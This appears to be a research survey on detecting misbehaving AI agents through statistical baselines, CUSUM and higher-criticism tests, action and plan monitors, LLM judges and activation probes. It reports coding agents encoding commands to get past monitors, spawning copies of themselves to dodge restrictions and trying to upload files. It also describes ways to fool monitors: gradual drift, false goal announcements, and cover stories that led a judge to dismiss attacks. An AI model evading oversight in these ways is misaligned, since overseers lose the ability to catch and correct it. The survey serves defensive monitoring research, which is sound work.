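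Counting the sessions that score above 3 works better. Among 10,000 normal sessions, about 13.5 should score that high, and the deviating sessions add about 12 more. An alarm set to go off at 21 or more such sessions also goes off 3.5% of the time when no sessions deviate, and it detects the deviation 87% of the time.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the best cutoff in advance. Higher criticism solves this by trying many cutoffs and keeping the most striking excess. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young researcher proud of 11 significant results at the 5% level out of 250 tests. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, turned Tukey's idea into a test that searches over significance levels. The operator sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, writes p₍ᵢ₎ for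 the i-th, and computes

HC = max over i of √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

where i usually runs up to n/2. Each term compares the share of p-values at or below p₍ᵢ₎ with the share expected by chance, in standard deviations.

The smallest p-values can make this maximum erratic, so Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, often recommend ignoring p-values of 1/n or less. For sets of 1,000 to 125,000 tests, the threshold that the maximum exceeds by chance 5% of the time is then between 3.17 and 3.30, compared with about 4.75 when those p-values are included. In the example, the expected excess is 3.4 standard deviations at a cutoff of 3 and 4.2 at a cutoff of 3.5, so higher criticism would usually raise an alarm.

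The alarm indicates that some sessions probably deviate, but not which ones. In the example, about half of the roughly 26 sessions that score above 3 are normal.

### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin's main result concerns how small a shift any test can detect. They write the share of deviating sessions as ε = n^(−β) and the shift in their scores as μ = √(2r ln n), so β measures rarity and r measures strength. For β between ½ and 1, the boundary is

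ρ\*(β) = β − ½ if β ≤ ¾, and (1 − √(1 − β))² if β > ¾

As n grows, the ideal likelihood ratio test separates the two cases almost perfectly when r is above ρ\*, and every test fails when r is below it. Higher criticism succeeds in the same region and does not require β or r to be known. A test on the largest score succeeds only when r exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))², which is a higher threshold than ρ\* when β is below ¾.

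With 10,000 sessions of which about 40 deviate, β is 0.6. The boundary is then r = 0.1, or a shift of 1.36 standard deviations, while the largest-score test needs about 1.58. The two boundaries meet at β = ¾, which corresponds to 10 deviating sessions in 10,000. With fewer deviating sessions, searching the whole tail has no advantage over the largest-score test in this theory. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails throughout this range because noise from the many normal sessions hides the effect of the few deviating ones.

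When the shift is small, an excess is easiest to detect near 2μ, even though deviating scores are most common near μ. Normal and deviating sessions are both rare that far out, but normal ones are so much rarer that the deviating ones are noticeable.

These boundaries describe very large samples, and higher criticism is unlikely to detect a shift of 1.36 in 10,000 sessions. At that shift, the expected excess is at most about 0.64 standard deviations at any cutoff, while higher criticism needs about 3.2. Donoho and Jin warn that the necessary sample can become enormous near the boundary. Their simulation used a million scores, 1,000 of them shifted by 2.04.

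*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) derives the boundary for a broad class of distributions, not only bell curves, and proves that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. It also reviews the case where deviating scores vary more than normal ones, which makes detection easier. If the variance of the deviating scores were 1.5 instead of 1, the boundary in the example would fall from 1.36 to 0.96.

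### What scoring within roles changes

The calculations above used role-adjusted scores. Suppose instead that the operator scores sessions against a pooled baseline, and that the roles' averages vary with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled standard deviation is then √(1 + 1) = 1.41, so a shift of 2.5 within a role is only 1.77 in pooled units. If the operator counts sessions above 3 in those units and keeps the same alarm rule, they detect the deviation about 25% of the time instead of 87%. In general, if role averages have standard deviation τ and sessions within a role have standard deviation σ, pooling divides the shift by √(1 + τ²/σ²).

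The operator can recover all of this loss by converting scores to contextual z-scores, with the role as the context, before combining sessions. The operator doesn't need a separate test for each role.

Testing each role separately also makes a deviation much easier to detect when it is confined to one role. If all 40 deviating sessions belong to a role with 1,000 sessions, they make up 4% of that role's sessions but only 0.4% of the total. About 26 of the role's sessions would score above 2.5, where the operator expects about 6.

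### Cumulative sums for each role

An operator who waits for 10,000 sessions may learn of a problem too late. Sequential tests update the evidence after every session. The standard one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for factory quality control. As Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe it, the test computes

Wₙ = max{0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ))}

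where f₀ is the distribution of behavior before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. The monitor raises an alarm when Wₙ exceeds a threshold b. Normal sessions tend to pull the sum down toward zero, and it can't go lower, so a long clean record doesn't delay the response to a new problem.

In role B, where the rate rises from 5% to 6%, each session with a bad action adds ln(0.06/0.05) = 0.182 to the sum. Each clean session subtracts 0.0106. False alarms are at least e^b sessions apart on average, so b = 13.8 gives at least a million sessions between them. The average delay before a true alarm is roughly

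ln(sessions between false alarms) / D

where D is the relative entropy of the new behavior from the old. For role B this comes to about 14,000 sessions. For role A, where the rate doubles from a very low level, it is about 36,000. If the company handles 10,000 sessions a day after the change, the alarm for A would still come first, in about four days against two weeks for B, because A has nine times the traffic. A pooled CUSUM that watches for a rise would probably stay quiet, because the pooled rate has fallen.

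Large changes are much quicker to find. If B's rate had doubled to 10%, the delay would be about 670 sessions, less than a day.

An agent can do damage before a sequential test raises an alarm. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) ran such tests on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools. In 48 streams of four tasks each with an active attack, one monitor stopped 25, after an average of 2.36 tasks. The other 23 ended before it raised an alarm. It raised no false alarms in 48 streams without an active attack. The paper concludes that short runs need limits on what the agent can access as well as monitoring.

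CUSUM requires the operator to specify f₁, the behavior after a change, which is often the very thing nobody can predict. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor learn it. Before each new session t, a classifier trained on earlier ones produces a function fₜ that should be high if behavior has changed. The monitor then computes the gain

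gₜ = fₜ(xₜ) − (average of fₜ over a calibration set)

and updates its evidence as Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λgₜ), where λ limits how much one session can count. If nothing has changed, the gains average out to about zero however the classifier chose fₜ. An alarm at M = 1/α therefore leaves at least about 1/α sessions between false alarms on average, provided the calibration set is large enough. In their experiments, 30 calibration sessions were enough.

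The monitors were tested on clinical notes that an AI system drafted for rheumatologists at a San Francisco hospital in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned what to measure detected the update substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. One of them used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about each note, and the answers showed that doctors were restructuring the drafts less often. Because the system had only one job, its baseline was in effect specific to a role.

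### The cost of watching many roles

Testing more roles raises the chance of a false alarm. If an operator tests 50 roles at the 1% level and nothing has changed in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each role is tested at the 0.02% level, and the threshold on a standard normal score rises from 2.33 to 3.54.

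With CUSUM, detection takes only about 28% longer when monitoring 50 roles instead of one, if the total number of false alarms stays the same. Each role's false alarms must then be 50 times as far apart, which adds ln 50 = 3.9 to a threshold of 13.8.

An operator who can tolerate a few false leads can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. It sorts the K roles from smallest p-value to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/K, and flags the first k roles. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false leads among the flagged roles is at most q. According to Donoho and Jin's 2015 review, this procedure suits effects that are rare but strong, while higher criticism suits effects that are rare and weak.

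This guarantee has to be modified for continuous monitoring. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any monitor with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually raise one. If no role ever changes and the operator stops at the first alarm, every flagged role is a false discovery, however long that took. They therefore measure error relative to the expected monitoring time. An operator who expects to monitor for at most 100 days and accepts an expected false share of 10% would set the limit at 0.1/100 = 0.001 per day. Roles played by one model surely depend on one another, and their procedures allow such dependence between streams if the evidence for each stream remains valid when the decision to stop uses all of them.

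When monitoring many streams of data, identifying which streams have changed can take more evidence than detecting that at least one has. For a language model, each stream could be a role, or a business that uses the model. Gong, Kipnis and Xie separate the two steps in *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024). They run one test per stream, such as CUSUM, and convert each result to a p-value using that stream's own baseline. They then apply higher criticism, which checks whether there are more small p-values than chance would produce. If it raises an alarm, they flag the streams with p-values up to the point where this excess is greatest. As the number of streams grows, the detection delay approaches the theoretical minimum in their model, which assumes independent, normally distributed data.

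### A small shift in every role

A model update can also change behavior slightly in all roles at once. Testing each role separately is then a poor strategy, because no role provides enough evidence alone. Suppose a company has 50 roles with 200 new sessions each, and every role's average score has risen by 0.05 standard deviations. For each role, the operator can compute

zₖ = √nₖ (x̄ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

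where nₖ is the number of new sessions, x̄ₖ their average score, and μₖ and σₖ the role's baseline average and standard deviation. Each zₖ is only about 0.7 on average, so 50 tests with the Bonferroni correction would find any change only 11% of the time. The operator can instead combine them as

Z = Σₖ √nₖ zₖ / √(Σₖ nₖ)

which averages 5 in this case and passes a 1% threshold 99.6% of the time. If some roles might rise while others fall, the shifts would cancel in Z, and the sum of the squared zₖ would be a better statistic.

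The average of the raw scores is no substitute. If 5% of traffic moved from a role with an average score of 0 to one with an average of 1, the pooled average would also rise by 0.05, even if behavior within each role stayed the same.

The operator can compare the total number of bad actions with the number expected from each role's old rate. In the reversal example, 10,000 new sessions include 9,000 in role A and 1,000 in role B. The expected total is 9 + 50 = 59 bad actions at the old rates, but the new rates produce 78 on average, which is 2.5 standard deviations higher. An operator who applied the old pooled rate would expect 108 and conclude that the model had improved. The comparison also works when bad actions rise by a similar proportion in every role. For example, OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

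### When sessions are dependent or the baseline is wrong

Most of these calculations assume that sessions are independent and that the operator knows the distribution of scores under normal behavior. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that independence is hard to defend for deployed models, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts. Agents can also copy one another, as in Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating.

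Even modest dependence between sessions can raise the false-alarm rate substantially. If sessions come in groups of 20 from the same customer and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what the operator assumes. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% then has an actual rate of 8.6%. Higher criticism can also raise a false alarm when requests are repeated. If a customer's script sends one odd but harmless request ten times, and each session scores 3.5 or more, those ten sessions alone would trigger an alarm in a set of 10,000. Grouping near-identical sessions before testing, or testing one per customer, reduces the problem but leaves less data to test.

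Errors in the baseline can do more damage, because these tests depend on the far tail of the normal scores. If the true standard deviation of those scores is 1.05 and the operator assumes 1, about 21 normal sessions in 10,000 will score above 3 instead of 13.5. The counting rule designed for a 3.5% false-alarm rate would then raise a false alarm more than half the time. Conformal p-values don't require an assumed standard deviation, but even a calibration set of 10,000 sessions has only about 13.5 that score above 3, so the expected count is as uncertain as the observed one.

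One remedy is to estimate the center and spread from the new scores, as Donoho and Jin did with gene data. This works when few scores deviate, but it would hide a small shift common to all sessions, because the estimated center would move too.

A baseline that the monitor updates from recent sessions has the same weakness. Suppose a role's average score rises by 0.0001 standard deviations per session and the monitor compares each session with the previous 1,000. The apparent shift never exceeds about 0.05 standard deviations, yet after 20,000 sessions the average has risen by 2. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found this weakness in simulations of agents that learn from one another. The monitor raised repeated alarms over legitimate learning when its baseline was fixed, but largely missed an agent that slowly turned bad when the baseline was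 rolling. They add that CUSUM has the same problem if its reference comes from recent data.

An operator can run both a fixed and a rolling baseline for each role and investigate when they disagree. If the fixed baseline triggers alerts and the rolling one does not, behavior has probably drifted gradually, and someone has to read sessions from the start and end of the period to judge whether the drift is acceptable.

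## Monitors that read agents' actions

An agent leaves a record of its tool calls, and sometimes of its plans and reasoning. Researchers have built several monitors that compare this record with some standard of normal behavior. The standard may depend on the agent's goal, its current task or the user's instructions, each of which overlaps with its role. None of the studies described here compares one baseline pooled across roles with separate baselines for each role, but several measured the effect of changing how much context a monitor had.

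### A baseline for each goal

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for supervising agents that keeps a separate baseline for each goal. The system reads cognitive events, such as setting a goal or reading from memory; actions, such as calling a tool; and coordination events, such as starting a subagent. Some agent software exposes only the actions, which limits what the system can check.

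For each goal g, MI9 builds a baseline B_g from how often each type of event, tool and sequence occurs. It then compares the distribution P of recent events with this baseline, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, B_g) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(B_g ‖ M), with M = ½ (P + B_g)

D is the relative entropy. The result is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 (in bits) when they do not overlap. For continuous measurements such as response time, MI9 uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether the new ones tend to rank higher or lower.

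To see why the goal matters, suppose an agent has two goals, answering billing questions and backing up customer records, and each accounts for half of its events.

| | Looks up a record | Writes a reply | Exports records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing baseline | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Backup baseline | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Pooled baseline | 40% | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| Suspicious billing session | 45% | 25% | 30% |

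The suspicious session has a divergence of 0.14 from the billing baseline but only 0.003 from the pooled one. A typical billing session has a divergence of 0 from its own baseline and 0.18 from the pooled one. The pooled monitor therefore rates the typical session as far more unusual than the suspicious one.

An agent may announce a new goal partway through its work. MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the announcement fits the agent's behavior and the outside context, and it keeps watching for manipulation of the goals. A misbehaving billing agent could announce that it is making a backup and then act exactly like a backup agent, so only outside evidence, such as a schedule with no backup on it, would expose the false announcement.

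When a goal is new, MI9 uses a baseline from similar goals. If there are none, it starts with conservative thresholds and refines them as data arrive. It also uses general anomaly detection while data are scarce. If that detector is trained on all goals together, masking occurs again for the goals with the least data.

Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of which were benign. Two alternatives that combined existing logging tools with a policy engine detected 93.98% and 68.52%. These results don't isolate the effect of the goal baselines, because MI9 also checks permissions and the order of actions, and the researchers did not test it without the goal baselines or with a pooled baseline. They attribute the 68.52% result to cognitive events that the system could not read.

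The scenarios cover ten kinds of attack, including prompt injection, data poisoning and unauthorized access. None is specifically about behavior that drifts while the goal stays the same, which is the problem the goal baselines address. The closest evidence is that MI9 gave an early warning before 67% of violations, compared with 34% and 11% for the alternatives. The paper attributes such warnings to drift detection, but the rules about the order of actions can produce them too. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the monitoring logs and scored the results, so the test provides little evidence of how well the divergence measure works on real agents.

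The paper's "false positive rate" of 0.0121% is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of normal sessions that the system flagged. A single false alarm would be 0.0121% of the total only if there were about 8,300 alarms, or eight per scenario. The number may instead be a fraction (0.0121), which would mean that 1.21% of alarms were false. In that case, if each scenario produced at most one alarm, the system would have flagged about 2.3% of normal sessions. At that rate, if only one scenario in a thousand contained an attack, about 96% of alarms would be false.

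### Profiles of normal tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns from an agent's past tool calls. The monitor reads the order, inputs and outputs of the calls from a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels based on which calls usually follow others. It then splits each record into short units. If an agent calls A1, A2, B and C, and the last two are on the same level, the units are A1→A2→B and A1→A2→C. A language model summarizes the conditions under which each unit occurs, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopedics. The monitor flags any new session that contains an unfamiliar unit or a familiar unit under the wrong conditions, such as a referral to an ear, nose and throat specialist for foot pain.

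Liu and colleagues tested this on an agent that refers patients to clinics and another that handles purchasing requests. Half of the abnormal sessions had unfamiliar sequences of calls, and the other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content. The researchers compared several language models with and without the profile. Their published results imply that each test had 300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions, which is enough to calculate the false-alarm rates.

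| Agent | Language model | Detection rate, no profile | False-alarm rate, no profile | Detection rate, with profile | False-alarm rate, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 2% | 97% | 8% |
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 2% | 93% | 6% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 4% | 93% | 7% |

The profile improved both rates in the second row. In the other three rows, it caught much more misbehavior but also flagged more normal sessions, so some of the gain may come from flagging sessions more readily.

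Each agent had its own profile and only one job, so the profile was in effect a role baseline. The researchers never combined the two agents' sessions into one profile, but they tried building the clinic agent's profile without splitting its sessions into units. With that profile, GPT-OSS-120B caught only 58% of abnormal sessions and wrongly flagged 74% of normal ones, while DeepSeek-V3 caught 90% and wrongly flagged 49%. In one case, the language model combined visits to gynecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single rule that left out the oncology visit.

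Combining different activities greatly worsened performance here, mostly because muddled rules caused false alarms. Masking is a different problem, because it happens even when the pooled baseline is an accurate summary. The result therefore supports keeping activities separate when a language model writes the profile, but is weaker evidence about statistical baselines for roles.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find security flaws in software. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 staged changes to the agent's sequence of steps. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public configuration file caused the agent to perform its role's normal steps in the wrong order, writing its report before checking whether the code ran properly.

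### Plans that fit the task

Instead of keeping a profile for each agent, a monitor can check whether a plan suits the task, as Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, proposes. One network turns the task into a list of numbers v_t, and another reads the steps of the plan in order and turns them into v_s. During training, the system minimizes

max(0, d(v_t, v_s) − d(v_t, v_n) + 1)

where d is distance and v_n represents a plan for some other task. This moves each task closer to its own plan than to other plans. The system also learns to reconstruct the steps from v_s, and a large reconstruction error suggests a malformed plan. Training adds the two objectives together, giving the second half weight.

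Advani trained the system on 5,752 valid plans. GPT-5 created anomalies for testing by inserting one to three wrong steps into other valid plans. For example, it added a search for new apps to a plan for changing a family's phone service.

The system reached an F1 of 0.75 when it learned only to reconstruct plans and ignored the task, 0.82 when it only matched plans to tasks, and 0.92 when it did both. The data in this comparison were balanced, so flagging every plan would score 0.67, only a little below the version that ignored the task. Knowing the task clearly helped the system detect anomalies, at least those of this kind.

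But a monitor needs to check an agent's plan against both its task and its role. If a customer asks a shop's support agent to write a ransom note for a novel, a monitor given only the task would not flag a plan to write it, even if the shop doesn't want its agent to write fiction. A monitor given only the role would miss a plan to cancel one customer's order when the request came from another, if cancelling orders is a normal part of the job.

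Advani chose a single threshold to maximize F1. The published results imply false-alarm rates of about 10% for plans written in ordinary language for businesses such as banks and phone companies, and 4% to 5% for plans written as tool calls. The detection rate was also lower for the ordinary-language plans, at 86% compared with 93%. Separate thresholds could even out the false-alarm rates, but the ordinary-language plans would still be harder to monitor.

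The system also made more mistakes on long plans, with an F1 of 0.96 for plans of two to five steps and 0.87 for plans of eleven or more. It tends to reconstruct long plans poorly even when they are valid, so roles that need many steps, such as coding, might trigger more false alarms than roles that need few.

Trajectory Guard caught 86% of the runs in one outside collection of failed or unsafe agent runs and 92% in another. These collections contain no normal runs, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed. It takes about 32 milliseconds per plan, while the language-model judges in the same study take more than half a second.

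### One detector for many domains

The strongest evidence for pooling comes from *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a single detector on five domains: reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and embodied tasks, in which an agent acts on objects around it. The detector is a version of the small open model Qwen3-4B. It reads the task and the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, then predicts whether something went wrong and at which step.

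The training data came from a collection of more than 60,000 trajectories. Half were normal, and the rest had artificial faults of three kinds: the agent failed at the task, wasted steps, or continued when the task was impossible or already finished. The detector's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for normal and faulty trajectories, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without this training. It identified the faulty step correctly 54% of the time, compared with 6% without the training.

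The researchers then removed all embodied tasks from the training data and tested the detector on those tasks. It scored 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% it scored when trained on them. Its score for finding the faulty step fell more, from 53% to 38%. The detector therefore learned most of what it needed to recognize these faults from other kinds of work, so it might be possible to start monitoring a new role without first training a detector for it.

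This doesn't contradict the case for role baselines. A pointless loop is a fault in almost any role, and pooling does little harm when a behavior is wrong everywhere. The detector also learned from labeled faults rather than from normal behavior alone, and always had the task description. A test of masking would need actions that are faults in one domain and normal in another.

Macro-F1 peaked at 85.3% with 50,000 pooled training examples and fell to 81.8% with the full set. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to negative transfer, in which training on some data makes a model worse on other data. Training a separate detector for each domain would have helped test this explanation, but they did not do so.

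### Sequences of states

Another way to describe an agent's behavior is as a Markov chain, a series of states in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The agent monitor ProbGuard uses this approach. If several roles share one chain, the pooled probability of moving from state i to state j is

p(j | i) = Σₖ wₖ(i) pₖ(j | i)

where pₖ(j | i) is the probability in role k and wₖ(i) is that role's share of all visits to state i. These weights can differ greatly from the roles' shares of total traffic. A role that accounts for 1% of sessions can dominate the estimate for a state that other roles seldom enter.

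For example, suppose that after opening a customer's record, an agent exports it 0.1% of the time in support and 40% of the time when making backups. If support accounts for 90% of visits to that state and backups for 10%, the pooled probability of an export is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.041

An export by a support agent then looks about 41 times as likely as it really is. Longer histories can help if the earlier steps reveal the role. For instance, if a backup always begins by checking a schedule, a chain that conditions on the last two or three states may distinguish the two cases.

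SentinelAgent checks whether each agent in a group conforms to its role, and represents the group's work as a graph of actions and messages. Its design is closer to role-conditional monitoring than ProbGuard's, but Advani describes its evaluation as qualitative, so there is no detection rate to compare with a pooled monitor's.

### Separate baselines in a simulated company

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested many detectors on the same logs from a simulated company with 200 employees and 23 software services. The detectors looked for 26 kinds of attack. The simulation contained no AI agents, but the problem is similar because each person or service has its own normal behavior.

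One detector kept a separate baseline for every person, device and service, and treated every deviation as an alarm. It found 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, it found only 7%. Another detector combined these deviations when they involved the same person or service, and gave less weight to common types. It found 49% within the same limit.

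Canale did not compare these baselines with a pooled one, and built none for whole teams or roles. A smaller experiment came closer to such a comparison. It used 39 cases of large, unauthorized data transfers to compare baselines for each hour of the day with baselines that ignored the hour. Nightly backups raise the amount of data copied between the company's sites to about 30 times its daytime level.

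| Kind of transfer | Cases | Found with hourly baselines | Found ignoring the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying between sites | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Reading whole database tables | 25 | 22 | 22 |

The hour mattered only for copying between sites, where the backups made large transfers look normal. The baselines that ignored the hour also raised ten false alarms, all from backup traffic at night. Masking predicts this pattern of missed attacks in one context and false alarms in another. However, the numbers are small, and Canale designed these baselines after noticing that other detectors had missed the attacks.

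### Judging actions against the user's intent

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checks whether their actions are consistent with what the user wanted, whereas the monitors described so far mostly check whether behavior matches past sessions or a known task. In 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review 99.9% of these agents' traffic. The monitor received the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

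The monitor found agents encoding commands to get past other monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. It found no sabotage or scheming. OpenAI concluded that its models can be too quick to work around restrictions when trying to finish a task. A judge that considers the user's intent can flag this behavior even if it is normal for coding agents.

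The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, along with others. Employees notice only some misbehavior, so this doesn't establish a detection rate. If the agent and monitor are similar models, they may share blind spots, or the monitor may even cover for the agent. OpenAI reduces these risks by checking sessions several times with different models, including older ones.

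### Does a judge with the full context already know the role?

A judge that can read the system prompt can take the role into account without a separate baseline. For example, it can accept a kidnapper's threat in a novel but flag one in a conversation about a refund. But the system prompt, unlike a role baseline, doesn't show how often each kind of behavior occurs in the role. Even a judge with good general knowledge of support agents could flag one shop's routine Monday export of sales records as suspicious, or excuse a rare export that the shop's own logs would show to be abnormal. A summary of normal sessions in the role could give the judge this missing information.

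Canale measured how much such context helps a judge. A small model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, reviewed alerts from other detectors and dismissed the ones it considered harmless. When it had information about each person's role, team, usual hours and devices, about 22 of all 73 attacks (30%) still had an alert after its review. Without this information, about 15 did (21%), with the same number of false alarms. Role was only one part of the information, so its own contribution is unknown.

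Even with the context, the judge made serious mistakes. Earlier detectors had found 39 of the 73 attacks, and the judge dismissed every alert for 17 of those 39. Gemini 4, a stronger model, dismissed every alert for 12.

Context can also mislead a judge if an attacker writes part of it. In another experiment, a language model playing the attacker added text to fields such as program names and justifications, saw the judge's verdict and tried again. In a separate test, direct commands to ignore the evidence rarely worked. Cover stories, such as a claim that the company's engineers had authorized a debugging session, worked better. Within eight attempts, they led Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to dismiss 56% of 27 attacks that it had previously flagged. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% of 24 attacks within four attempts. This is another reason to take the role from the configuration.

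A threshold shared across roles can cause masking in a judge's scores too. This can happen even if the judge takes the role into account, because the same score may still mean different things in different roles. An operator can give each role its own threshold without retraining the judge.

### A direct test

To find out whether role baselines help with language-model agents, researchers would need to run different monitors on the same trajectories at the same total false-alarm rate, then report the detection rate for each role. One model could act as a support agent, a database administrator, a programmer and a research assistant, with 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the traffic. All four roles should have the same tools, so that a monitor can't identify the role from the available tools. Their normal behavior should partly overlap. For example, the administrator might export records often and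 the support agent rarely.

The comparison should include at least these monitors:

| Monitor | Baseline or input | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All roles together | One |
| Pooled, with role thresholds | All roles together | One per role |
| Role-conditional | One baseline per role | One per role |
| Randomly divided | One baseline per random group, with groups the size of the roles | One per group |
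| Judge without role | Trajectory with role information removed | One |
| Judge with role | Full trajectory | One |
| Judge with role thresholds | Full trajectory | One per role |

The first two monitors differ only in their thresholds, so comparing them would show how much of any gain an operator can get without building new baselines. The third would show what separate baselines add. The fourth would show how much dividing the data hurts detection when the labels carry no information. Comparing the last three would show how much a judge improves from being told the role and how much it improves from role-specific thresholds. The first four monitors should use the same features and scoring method, and their baselines should be built from the same total set of sessions.

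The misbehavior should be of three kinds. The first is an action that is normal in another role, such as the support agent exporting customer records. The second is an action that is abnormal in every role, such as sending passwords to a stranger. The third is a bad practice that is common in its own role, such as a programmer forcing tests to pass. This bad practice should also appear in the sessions used to build the baselines. If the theory is right, role baselines will have a clear advantage on the first kind and little or none on the second. All the baselines should do badly on the third kind, which a judge has the best chance of catching.

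Researchers could produce the misbehavior with instructions or fine-tuning, then have people check the labels, since a model may fail to misbehave when told to. The monitors must not see those instructions. The misbehavior should include cases of the right persona acting badly and cases of the wrong persona, because a monitor may detect one kind much better than the other.

A reasonable start would be to set thresholds using 2,000 trusted sessions per role. At a 1% false-alarm rate, about 20 of them would exceed the threshold, which gives a typical relative error of about 22%. Another 2,000 normal sessions per role would measure the actual false-alarm rate. The researchers could weight each role's sessions by its share of traffic. They should adjust every monitor to a total false-alarm rate of 1% on the normal test sessions before comparing detection rates. Otherwise, a monitor could appear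 better only because it raises more alarms, as may have happened in part of the *TraceAegis* test.

With 200 misbehaving sessions of each kind per role, the standard error of a detection rate would be at most 3.5 percentage points. Using the same sessions for every monitor makes the comparison more precise. If b sessions are caught only by the first monitor and c only by the second, the researchers can compute

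z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For example, if 30 of the 200 sessions are caught only by the role-conditional monitor and 12 only by the pooled monitor, the role-conditional monitor's catch rate is 9 percentage points higher. A difference this large would rarely happen by chance (z = 2.8).

The researchers should repeat the test with some role labels wrong, and with only 100, 300 or 1,000 calibration sessions for the rarest role. This would show how much data an operator needs, and how reliable the labels must be, before separate baselines are worth using.

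## Monitors that read activations

A monitor that reads actions can catch only misbehavior that leaves a trace in the record. Activations may change even when the agent's text looks ordinary, so they offer a second source of evidence. Researchers mostly use two designs. One averages the activations from trusted sessions into a center and flags any response that falls too far from it. The other is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize a particular kind of misbehavior. Most probes are linear and compute

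s(h) = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations. Training chooses the direction w and the constant b so that bad examples score higher than good ones.

Both designs need normal responses to set a threshold, and the first also needs them to place its center. If normal activations differ between roles, both designs depend on which roles those responses came from.

### One center for agents with different jobs

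Within a single kind of task, one center can serve agents with quite different jobs. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, describe AcMAS, a detector for groups of cooperating agents. It reads the final layer of the network at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each response, and computes

μ = average of h/‖h‖ over normal responses

δ(h) = 1 − ⟨h/‖h‖, μ⟩

AcMAS raises an alarm when δ exceeds a threshold, 0.12 by default. Dividing by the length ‖h‖ leaves only the direction of the activations, so δ is small when a response's activations point in the same direction as the average for normal responses. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, δ does not account for how much each feature normally varies. All agents that run on the same model share one center.

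The attacks were meant to look harmless. In one, agents read passages about sound that nudged them toward denying that hertz measure pitch. In another, a search of the user's notes returned a request to give a stranger permanent access to a smart lock. A third planted false memories, such as that Groundhog Day falls on March 15.

Across five datasets, AcMAS's F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.93 to 0.95 when the agents answered in fixed rounds. It was 0.92 to 0.94 when each agent worked at its own pace in a specialized role, such as coordinator or reviewer. False-alarm rates were 4% to 7%. The best competing method, which detects attacks from the pattern of messages between agents, had an F1 of 0.69 to 0.74 with fixed rounds and 0.41 to 0.46 with specialized agents working at their own pace.

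AcMAS needs only about 50 normal traces, after which F1 levels off. It also needs examples of attacks, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on labeled data.

Xu and colleagues give no results by role, in the main text or the appendices, but their totals partly show whether the attacks moved activations further than the roles did. In one dataset, five agents had different jobs, from retrieving documents to writing the final answer. Pooled across all five, about 95% of normal responses fell inside the threshold and about 95% of attacked ones fell outside it. Most of the roles must therefore lie closer to the center than most of the attacks. One role could still be an exception. If the five agents produced equal numbers of responses, a 5% overall false-alarm rate could mean 25% for one of them and zero for the rest.

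The attacks may also have been easier to detect than they look. In the memory example, the attacked agent has its own system prompt, which tells it to "convince" the other agents of its answer. Activations at the end of a response reflect everything the model has read, so the detector may partly have recognized that instruction. If so, it might also flag an honest agent whose job is to argue one side of a debate.

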